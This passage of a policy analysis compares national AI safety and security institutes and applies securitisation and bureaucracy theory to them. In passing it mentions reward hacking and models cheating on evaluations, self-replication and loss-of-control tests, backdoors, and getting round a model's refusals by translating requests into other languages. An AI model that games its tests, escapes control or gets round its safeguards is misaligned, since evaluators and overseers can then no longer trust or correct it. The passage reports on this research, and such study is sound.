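Securitisation starts when a speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces an urgent threat to its existence. This valuable thing, called the "referent object", is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or an animal species. An audience then has to accept the claim, whether that is the whole public or a small group of political, military or business leaders. If it does, the government can take emergency measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as suspending civil rights.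 If it doesn't, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

Buzan and his co-authors described this as a move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". They were wary of it because emergency measures can escape legal and democratic control. Critics reply that some problems, such as climate change, are serious enough to need this treatment.

The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war while handling road safety through ordinary policy.

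### How well does the theory fit AI institutes?

Peter Kyle announced the British name at a security conference, and Howard Lutnick announced the American one in a press statement. Kyle talked about protecting citizens from crime and hostile states and about keeping human control over AI, while Lutnick wanted to protect national security and American dominance in AI standards.

The most important audiences for a small technical institute are the politicians who approve its budget, the companies that let it test their models and the security agencies that share secrets with it, rather than the public. In the United States, it also has to convince the president. Donald Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026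 to keep America ahead in AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump thus accepted that AI matters for national power, but not that AI itself is a threat.

Neither government gave its institute emergency powers. The closest thing to an emergency measure was the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to block foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and the US centre had little influence on that decision. The institutes' new names therefore did not amount to securitisation by the strict definition. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study of China, uses a looser third criterion, which only requires a government to redirect money or adopt new policies or practices. The British government met it by creating the criminal misuse team, and Lutnick met it by giving the US centre new duties related to Chinese AI.

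The theory also explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains how different governments then act, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They measured which words appear close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely tied to "health" in European Union texts, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese ministry could not have copied the British name change by swapping one word for the other.

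Guo and Zhang didn't study Britain, and their American texts include the Biden order that Trump revoked. Their method also can't show what an institute's staff work on day to day.

### Did security language help offices survive?

If the survival claim is true, offices that adopted security language in 2025 should have kept their staff and access to models, while comparable offices that did not should have lost theirs. The table lists the cases closest to this comparison.

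| Office or programme | Security language? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes, in its name and remit | Kept most of its research and a large budget, but lost access to at least one model in 2026 |
| US centre | Yes, in its duties but not its name | Kept testing, but lost influence and had to stop publishing assessments in 2026 |
| FBI task force on foreign influence | Yes, from the start | Closed in 2025 |
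| CISA staff on election misinformation | Yes, as part of a security agency | Put on leave in 2025 |
| NSF grants on misinformation and diversity | Mostly no | Many cancelled in 2025, some restored by courts |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Mostly no | Still in force in late 2026, awaiting revision |
| British AI assurance programme | No | Received an £11 million fund |

The US centre offers the best support for the claim. It survived 2025 while NIST, its parent agency, faced proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff, as CIO Dive noted. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support.

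But security language may not be why the centre survived. A few days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was planning a name that still included "safety". A draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities. The final name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. On that reading, the centre survived because it promised to help American companies.

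The centre's later history counts against the claim. Transformer concluded in the summer of 2026 that the centre was not under threat but had been "sidelined". Trump's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks related to AI readiness, compared with a budget of $15 million. At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, which can have many causes but would be unexpected in a protected office.

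Security language may even have contributed to the sidelining, because making an office's work seem important can lead more powerful offices to compete for it. If testing AI is a matter of national security, the national cyber director has a stronger claim to control it than a standards agency does. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the energy, defence or foreign affairs department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

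The UK institute has done much better, but it may not have needed protection. Nothing in ministers' 2025 statements suggests that they were considering closing it. It also has unusually good connections, which probably help it more than the word "security" does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

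The FBI and CISA cases are the strongest evidence against the claim. Both groups worked on threats to elections within agencies that had security missions, but the administration cut them anyway because it associated their work with censorship. Security language seems to offer little protection once a subject has become partisan. It might still help keep a subject from becoming partisan, but none of these cases tests that, and none of the offices closely resembles an AI institute.

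### What the framing costs

Secrecy is particularly damaging to institutes that rely on their findings to persuade people. When the White House stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments, it took away much of the centre's influence. Once officials can withhold results on security grounds, outsiders also have trouble telling whether a withheld result was dangerous or just embarrassing.

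The institutes also depend on defence and intelligence bodies for secret knowledge about weapons. The UK institute has partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. In the United States, NIST describes close partnerships with the national security community and requires the centre's employees to be American citizens. But armed forces and spy agencies are also customers for AI, and they may want their own systems approved quickly even if they want an enemy's tested thoroughly.

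Competition with China can displace safety in a similar way. The US centre now has to track who is ahead in AI as well as look for dangers. In a race, every delay seems to help the other side, including one to fix a dangerous fault.

The US centre and the UK institute both work on loss of control, though one might also expect security officials to neglect it because no enemy is behind it. None of the US centre's six teams is named after it, but the Agent Security team studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. NIST lists this beside jailbreaking and agent hijacking, which are attacks by people. The centre has also written about models that cheat on evaluations, and its October 2026 guidance addresses loss of control directly. The UK institute publishes far more on the subject than it did before its renaming.

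So the framing has not stopped research on loss of control, but it may be a bigger obstacle to acting on the results. A government can respond to foreign hackers by strengthening its defences while it carries on building AI. But if the threat comes from its own companies' models, the remedy may be to slow those companies down, which conflicts with the aim of staying ahead.

### The AI Now Institute's objection

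The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, objected to the British change as soon as ministers announced it, on grounds of security rather than bias. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, warned that "under the banner of security" the institute might test AI systems superficially and clear them for military use before they were ready. She argued that the models are themselves a security problem, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

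Two months later, Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, made the longer argument. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr separated the job of experts, who estimate how likely a technology is to kill people and how many, from the job of society, which then decides through its elected representatives and regulators how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

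Khlaaf and West argue that no government has set a comparable limit for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have applied their own ideas of acceptable risk. They accuse these groups of using the race with China and "speculative" fears about extinction to justify faster military adoption of AI. They also say the field has borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and weakened their meaning. Safety engineers test a system for one specific use against an agreed limit, while AI evaluators often test a general model with no particular use in mind.

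The UK institute does not seem to have answered publicly, but its founding documents suggest a good reply. It said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe, so it does not approve systems. Its researchers measure risks and ministers decide what to do, which is close to Starr's own division of labour. Defence ministries will probably buy AI whether or not the institute tests it, and the tests can at least warn them of weaknesses. The incidents of 2026 have also made loss of control look less speculative than it did when Khlaaf and West wrote.

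This reply addresses the charge that the institute certifies models, but not the lack of a limit on acceptable risk. If ministers never set that limit, a buyer can treat the institute's testing as approval, whatever the institute intended. The institute's usual tests also wouldn't establish whether a model is reliable enough for a military task, because a model might refuse every request for help with hacking and still misread a satellite image. And the institute can't be fully insulated from industry while it needs companies' permission to see their unreleased models.

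### What HIV gained and lost as a security issue

The response to HIV was an earlier test of the same strategy. In January 2000, speakers at the UN Security Council presented HIV as a security threat, and in July the council passed a resolution on it. That year Al Gore, then US vice president, said that HIV "strikes at the military, and subverts the forces of order and peacekeeping".

Supporters wanted money and the attention of world leaders, and they got some of both. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, concluded that the security argument had raised the disease to the highest levels of international politics and increased funding, but they didn't estimate by how much. The argument can't explain all the new money, because foreign aid was already rising, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003, according to *The history of AIDS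 exceptionalism*.

Researchers mostly warned of possible harms rather than measuring actual ones. Feldbaum and colleagues worried that aid would go to strategically important countries rather than the neediest ones. They pointed out that armies make prevention harder for soldiers and nearby civilians when they keep infection rates secret. They also feared that a security approach would increase the stigma on drug users and sex workers and make people suspicious of health workers' motives. *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* raised similar concerns, including that governments would treat soldiers and elites first and give intelligence and military bodies more power over patients.

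The evidence for the threat also weakened. In 1998 the UN's AIDS programme estimated that rates of sexually transmitted disease in armed forces were generally two to five times those among civilians. Later estimates put HIV rates among soldiers at about the same level as among civilians or slightly higher. Some analysts had predicted that children orphaned by AIDS would turn to crime or extremism, but other research found that relatives were looking after most of them. An AI institute that justifies its budget by the threat of a particular kind of attack also risks losing support if the attack doesn't come.

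Rushton doubts that HIV was ever fully securitised, because UN bodies did not come to discuss it mainly as a security issue. That may be why the drawbacks stayed limited. Health organisations kept treating HIV as a health problem and used the security argument to get extra support. The British and American governments instead wrote security into the remits of their AI institutes, which leaves fewer people to do the work in any other way.

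### Framing or a real rise in danger?

AI models became much better at hacking and at acting on their own while governments were adopting security language. Either development could explain why institutes did more work on severe risks. Securitisation theory can't show which explanation is right, because it sets aside the question of whether a threat is real.

Some evidence suggests that the UK institute is publishing more on loss of control because better models pose a real danger. A new emphasis on hostile states and criminals would not account for the increase, and models' success rates on the institute's self-replication tests have risen steeply.

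Other changes were political choices. The growing capability of models does not explain why ministers excluded bias or why Lutnick made the US centre resist foreign regulation. The difference between the two countries is also at least partly political. Both bodies were testing many of the same models, yet one had several times the other's budget and far more influence on its government.

None of this shows how much work on catastrophic risk the institutes would have done without security language. The best available way to estimate that is to compare them with institutes that dealt with the same models but kept "safety" as their stated purpose.

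## How do institutes in other countries divide the two kinds of risk?

Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have kept "safety" in the names of their AI institutes, and all four institutes have worked on societal harms. In 2026 the Canadian and Japanese governments gave their institutes more security work, largely because of AI-enabled cyber-attacks. Neither government announced that its institute would stop studying bias. France and the European Union instead divide work on the two kinds of risk among several agencies.

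### Canada

Canada set up its institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The institute does research and publishes guidance, but it cannot make companies follow that guidance. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the renamed US centre.

CAISI's web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, describes two groups of risks. One comes from AI-generated content and includes impersonation and fraud, which hurt ordinary people and are also crimes. The other comes from AI systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The description mentions neither bias nor hacking, but the institute has funded work on bias and received money to address hacking.

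Most of the research happens outside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, describes two streams of research. Researchers propose their own projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and the government commissions others from the National Research Council, its research agency. By late 2025 the council had started 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

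The project most clearly about societal harms is a research network on dialect bias, where a model works less well for people who speak a minority variety of a language. The network started in November 2025, nine months after British ministers told their institute not to focus on bias. A second network, started the same month, studies what happens when AI-generated content enters the justice system.

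Canada's institute began with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts CIFAR's awards for 2025 at C$2.4 million. The institute also works on loss of control. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would join the UK institute's Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian teams will each receive up to C$165,000 a year through the project.

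Canada's emphasis moved towards security in 2026. In June the government promised the institute C$50 million in its new AI strategy, as BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported. Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer* describes the money as an expansion to monitor risks, conduct research and evaluate AI systems, which could cover either kind of risk.

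Later announcements were more specific. In October, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership they had launched in 2024 as the "Science of AI Safety Partnership". In the new text, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they call it a partnership on AI security. They plan to explore coordinated evaluations and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

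On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence. An attack on federal systems had just affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The government said the attackers had used AI, but Solomon would not give details of the investigation. The C$2 million is 4% of C$50 million, but almost as much as CIFAR awarded for all its AI safety research in 2025. Solomon did not say the money would come out of other projects.

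### Japan

Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, involves an unusually wide range of ministries. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, from health and agriculture to defence and the police, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the institute's overview of its work. Its staff work inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute's scope includes effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data. Like the Canadian institute, it advises and can't penalise anyone.

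The institute's best-known product is a guide for companies that want to test their own AI systems. AISI Japan (2025) lists ten things for them to examine:

- toxic output
- misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

AISI Japan published its guide to evaluating AI safety, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, in September 2024 and revised it in July 2026 to cover AI agents. The institute still defines AI safety broadly, as a state that combines safety and fairness with privacy, security and transparency, and it counts psychological and economic harm among the risks to society. The summary of the revised guide cites the UK institute's 2023 founding paper, although British ministers have since dropped bias from that institute's focus.

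However, a checklist is easy to broaden when others run the tests, and Japan's institute did little testing itself. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute, that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations. It was not checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. Officials blamed a shortage of people and money, and said the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

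At that point it had 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs at other agencies, and the plan lists a supplementary budget of ¥380 million. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. The government then set aside ¥8.8 billion in extra funding, 23 times the earlier sum, although some of it pays another agency for research on robot safety. The Cabinet Office plans more cautiously for 60 staff in the first year and 100 within three years.

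The plan also shows how the government would divide some of the new posts. It asked ministries to lend the institute 13 people:

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, plus data quality and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use AI, including improper uses | 1 |
| Administration and international cooperation | 4 |

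Few governments have published such a breakdown, but this one covers only the borrowed staff, and the numbers were still under negotiation. The five posts on particular fields aren't all about societal harms, because a guideline for robots may be mostly about preventing physical accidents. Even so, officials who had just complained about the lack of security work did not assign most of the posts to it.

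The Cabinet Office's testing plans also mix the two kinds of risk. Its timetable groups chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement together for future evaluations. Officials also want the institute to help with investigations under Article 16 of Japan's 2025 AI law, which concerns AI that violates people's rights. Their examples include discrimination in education and hiring caused by biased or false information. The law has no fines, but it gives the government a continuing reason to ask the institute for work on bias.

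Still, attention to security has grown faster than attention to societal harms in the government's public statements. In June the government proposed a larger role for the institute in evaluating advanced models, along with support for technology to detect AI-generated disinformation, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*. The cabinet adopted the revised strategy in July. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* linked the revision to the threat of cyber-attacks and the launch of models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

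On 30 October, less than seven months after the Cabinet Office's criticism, the institute published its own technical security test of how well the Chinese model GLM-5.3 can write code for attacks. It found that the model was more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 has open weights, so the institute did not need the developer's permission to test it. Access to unreleased models will be harder to get. Japan's ruling party wants foreign companies to ask the institute to test their models before release. The institute's agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025, covers sharing information and developing tests, but Japan's Cabinet Office does not mention early access among the agreement's main terms.

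### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The government had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, for research on trustworthy technology in general. As part of a university, the centre can't regulate companies. It works closely with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

In late 2024 the authority tested four language models, from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, for cultural bias. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get the models to produce stereotypes in English and in their own languages. They included experts on culture and language, who could recognise local stereotypes that an American engineer might miss. The authority reported in February 2025 that participants had more success in the regional languages than in English.

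The results show that a developer can fix a problem in English and leave it in Thai or Malay. They don't measure how often ordinary users see biased answers, because the participants were looking for failures. This kind of work suits a small country with several official languages, and it doesn't require secret knowledge or unreleased models.

Testing in several languages also matters for security. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer a translation of it, so an attacker could use translation software to get round the safeguards. Singapore and the UK have led multilingual tests for the international network of institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists Canadian contributions in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking.

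Singapore's institute doesn't have to cover all of AI security, because the country's Cyber Security Agency published its own guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. The institute's main change since then has been to move from testing chatbots to testing agents, which can do more damage when an attacker misleads them.

### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. The science ministry planned for about 30 staff in 2025. The ministry named three sources of risk for the institute to study: the technology's limitations, people who misuse it, and loss of control. Bias fits under the first, although the ministry did not list it separately.

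South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, strengthened the institute's legal position. The law provides for an AI safety institute, but gives the power to investigate and fine companies to the science minister. The law deals with the two kinds of risk separately. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce safety risks. Companies that use AI in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare have other duties, including providing human oversight and explaining the system's decisions.

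The law gives the institute tasks related to safety, so the science ministry can deal with an unfair hiring system without assigning it to the institute. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year of enforcement.

To address societal harms, South Korea pledged in 2024 to spend $7.2 million over four years on research into detecting AI-generated content and reducing its risks. On security, its institute took part in the 2025 joint test of AI agents. The institute may also do more work on industry standards, because the United States has since signed agreements on them with South Korea and Japan, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

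### France

France founded its institute in January 2025 without creating a new organisation. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known by its French initials as INESIA, coordinates four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a computer science research institute
- LNE, a laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms

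The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, runs France's institute jointly with the economy ministry's department for business. France therefore gave security officials a role in running its institute from the beginning, while Britain and the United States placed theirs in departments for science and commerce. But the economy ministry shares control, and two of the institute's four members do general research and measurement.

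INESIA has no legal powers of its own. The staff and money belong mainly to its members, so a budget for the institute would be a poor measure of how much France spends on each kind of risk.

The members' work gives a better idea of how the risks are divided. In February 2025, ANSSI and partner agencies from other countries published guidance on cyber-attacks against AI systems. At about the same time, PEReN worked with Viginum to release a free tool for detecting AI-generated content. Viginum is a French agency that looks for foreign interference online and belongs to the same defence secretariat as ANSSI. Research on fake content can therefore continue under security officials, though they may care more about a foreign government's propaganda than about a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate.

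### The European Union

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the six bodies that can fine AI companies. It is part of the European Commission's digital policy department and has more than 125 staff. Many of them work on research funding and industrial policy, so its headcount isn't comparable with a testing institute's. The office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

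#### The code of practice

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Its definition of the term includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it could cover large-scale discrimination as well as a biological attack.

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more selective. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security have to assess four risks in every model it covers:

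- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The fourth is partly a societal harm, since it includes attempts to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify.

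Early drafts of the code put large-scale discrimination on the main list of risks, but in March 2025 the independent experts drafting it moved discrimination to a list of additional risks. This was a month after Britain told its institute not to focus on bias, though one decision did not necessarily cause the other. The experts had a legal reason as well as a political one, because they had to identify risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants.

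#### Rights in the rest of the law

The Act handles most discrimination through rules on how companies and public bodies use AI. Systems for hiring, education, credit and policing count as "high-risk". Their providers must check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and some users must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and bodies that protect equality or other rights can ask for documents.

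The AI Office has some part in this work. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the uses of AI that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work or school. But the Office's own testing of models concentrates on systemic risks, and a national authority would normally handle a biased hiring system.

On paper, this is a better way to handle bias than the British government's funding for fairness projects and AI assurance, because a named authority has a legal duty and companies can't simply decline to cooperate. In practice, the rights-based duties have been delayed. The Commission announced a 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk AI in November 2025, as Japan's Cabinet Office recorded. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so the duties for uses such as hiring will start in December 2027. The Commission can already fine a developer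 that ignores the risk of cyber-attacks, but job applicants will wait more than a year longer for the Act's main protections against biased hiring software.

### The six bodies compared

| Body | Parent | Powers | Money and staff | Societal harms | Security risks | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Industry department | Advice only | C$50 million over five years from 2024, then C$50 million promised in 2026 | Research on dialect bias | C$2 million for cyber defence | More security work |
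| Japan | Agency under the economy ministry and Digital Agency | Advice only | 31 staff in April 2026, ¥8.8 billion in extra funding | Guide that includes fairness | Test of GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Far more money, and its own security tests |
| Singapore | University research centre | None | S$50 million for the centre in 2022 | Multilingual and cultural testing | Tests of agents for fraud and data leaks | From chatbots to agents |
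| South Korea | Government-funded laboratory | Minister holds them | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | National funding for research on synthetic content | Joint test of agents | Basis in law from 2026 |
| France | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None of its own | Mainly its members' | Tool for detecting AI-generated content | Guidance on cyber-attacks against AI | Founded in January 2025 |
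| EU | European Commission | Information requests, evaluations and fines | More than 125 staff in the whole office | Guidelines on banned uses | Code of practice on severe risks | Model rules enforced, rules for high-risk uses delayed |

Several entries in the societal column are about AI-generated content, which also helps criminals and hostile governments. If that column counted only research on unfair treatment, Korea and France would have no entry. Governments may find it easier to support research on fake content than research on bias because security officials, police and child-protection groups all want fake content addressed.

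### The international network

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. France was a founding member, although it did not set up its institute, INESIA, until two months later. China and India have similar institutes but were not among the ten members. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

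The founders chose four areas for cooperation: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Their first projects covered synthetic content, risk assessment methods and joint testing of models. Canada and Australia led the work on synthetic content and published a research agenda in July 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Japan led a track on joint testing. Societal harms were a substantial part of the network's early work, even though the American hosts focused on national security in their own testing.

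A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

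It is less clear how much the network's purpose changed. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the official word, "re-focus", while CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes both a new name and a new mandate. The network has certainly put more emphasis on method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the members now concentrate on the science behind evaluations. At a later meeting in Seoul, they continued work on a shared best-practice document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

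Unlike the British name change, this one did not favour security over societal harms, since good measurement is as useful for assessing dialect bias as for assessing hacking. The new name probably also made cooperation easier, because the British and American members had by then both dropped "safety" from their names and the Trump administration disliked the word. Members with different politics can agree on testing methods, such as how many times to repeat a test, even if they disagree about which risks matter most.

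The emphasis on evaluation may still disadvantage some of the older work. Labelling AI-generated images and detecting them after publication fit the new purpose less well because they involve more than testing a model. Even with a shared method, each government still chooses which measurements to fund.

### What goes with a broad remit?

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts AI institutes into three groups. In Britain and the United States, the government builds its own ability to evaluate models. In the EU and France, officials rely on law and market rules. In Singapore, Canada and South Korea, the research community leads and produces practical guidance. Japan hopes to combine the best of all three.

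The grouping captures a real difference between testing models and helping companies use them safely, but it fits individual countries less well. France's institute has a defence secretariat as a parent body and enforces no law, while South Korea has a binding AI law. Four other features might explain why some bodies cover more kinds of risk.

#### Parent ministry

Industry and digital ministries have a reason to care about ordinary failures, because people who distrust AI may not buy it. The Canadian institute links safety to "responsible adoption", and Japanese officials want theirs to help make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. Work on fairness fits these aims. But the British institute was in a science department when ministers excluded bias, and the US centre is in the Commerce Department. The French institute works on AI-generated content even though its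 parent is a security body.

#### Legal duty

A law can keep a subject on the government's agenda when ministers lose interest in it. Japan's AI law gives its institute a reason to study discrimination, and the EU's law requires national authorities to prevent it. The EU also shows that this protection is limited, because lawmakers can postpone a duty. A legal duty also does not necessarily broaden the institute's own work. The EU made other authorities responsible for bias, which left its AI Office freer to concentrate on severe risks.

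#### Size

An institute's size seems to affect how deeply it can examine a risk more than how many risks it includes. Japan's institute had one of the broadest scopes with a staff of 31. Its guide covered many risks because writing advice takes far fewer people than running tests. The US centre, with about the same number of staff, concentrated on national security. The UK institute is much larger than either and has a formal exclusion that neither Canada nor Japan has adopted.

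#### Closeness to developers

The UK institute and the US centre have had the most early access to frontier models, and most of the model tests each has published are for dangerous capabilities, where early access matters most. Singapore, by contrast, can study stereotypes in models that are already public. Japan's security ambitions have also grown along with its wish for early access.

This explanation fits best, but cause and effect could be reversed. Companies may give institutes early access because those institutes have security expertise and contacts with intelligence agencies. An institute with early access can also still address societal harms, since the UK institute planned to test societal impacts before release in 2024. The EU obtained its access through law rather than a close relationship with companies, and its code still puts weapons, hacking and loss of control on the main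 list of risks.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the four features could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six bodies can cover at most six of them. The cases also aren't independent. Japan's ruling party explicitly used the UK institute as its benchmark, and Canada pays for alignment research through a British programme. A country may adopt more security work because Britain did, regardless of its own ministry, law or size.

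All of these governments also faced the same improvement in AI's hacking ability in 2026. The Canadian government announced its cyber-defence funding days after disclosing an attack, and Japan revised its national strategy soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. Both decisions can be explained without a change of parent ministry.

The cases are more useful for testing whether a condition is necessary. An institute can move towards security without a defence ministry above it, as those in Canada and Japan did under economic departments. A government can also increase security testing without excluding bias from its institute's work. Canada started a dialect project and cyber-defence research within about a year of each other, and Japan plans to study both biological weapons and discrimination. Whether these institutes can keep doing both well will depend on how much of the promised money and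 staff they get.

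## What do theories of bureaucracy say about how agencies choose their tasks?

Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why government agencies put effort into some duties and neglect others. Some focus on the agency's staff, its reputation or how easily people can measure its work. Others focus on the politicians who control it. Political control best explains the abrupt changes at the US centre in 2025, but it explains less about the UK institute, where interest in bias had faded before ministers excluded the topic.

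### Staff and early tasks

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) drew on studies of agencies from the CIA to the Postal Service. He argued that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks, which may differ from the tasks in its founding law. Legislators often set vague goals, so staff have to work out what to do each day. Their decisions tend to be shaped by their earlier jobs, their profession's values and the problems that arrive first. Once they agree on their main task, other work gets less energy and money.

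Front-line staff, whom Wilson calls "operators", strongly influence how an agency chooses its tasks. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) explains that they define an agency's culture by what they do, how they do it and what they pass on to others. At an AI institute, the operators are the researchers who design and run the tests.

Managers in government have less reason than managers in business to direct what their staff do. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson compares a vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a McDonald's restaurant. McDonald's has more rules, including a 600-page manual, but a restaurant manager who serves people faster earns more money. The registry's manager can't keep any savings, hire and fire freely or choose the office's goals, because legislators and other outsiders control these. Public managers therefore concentrate on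 satisfying outsiders, and other influences often shape their staff's work.

One of Wilson's examples is the FBI, which historically concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug dealing and other organised crime. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) writes that the FBI did this because robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and because drug cases carried a greater risk of corruption and scandal.

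If Wilson's theory holds for AI institutes, the backgrounds of the people an institute hires in its first year or two should be a better guide to its later work than its name. The theory would fail if the same researchers switched subjects soon after a minister told them to.

The UK institute's persuasion research fits the theory well. A cognitive neuroscientist had led the societal impacts team since 2024, and the team's work on persuasion continued after the institute was renamed. The US centre also kept testing for national security risks.

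Staff habits can't explain why the centre added work on Chinese models so quickly. The first American institute had no comparable programme, yet the centre published its count of Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers within four months of Howard Lutnick's instructions.

Wilson's theory is also hard to refute because it allows for so many influences. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) quotes his remark that agencies "are not billiard balls" that outside forces push around. He thought officials' choices also reflect their workload, their colleagues' expectations and their own convictions. Reason's review, *Getting Down to Details*, criticized him for offering almost as many explanations as facts. Researchers could still check the prediction about early hiring, for example by comparing an institute's first job advertisements with its later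 publications.

### Reputation

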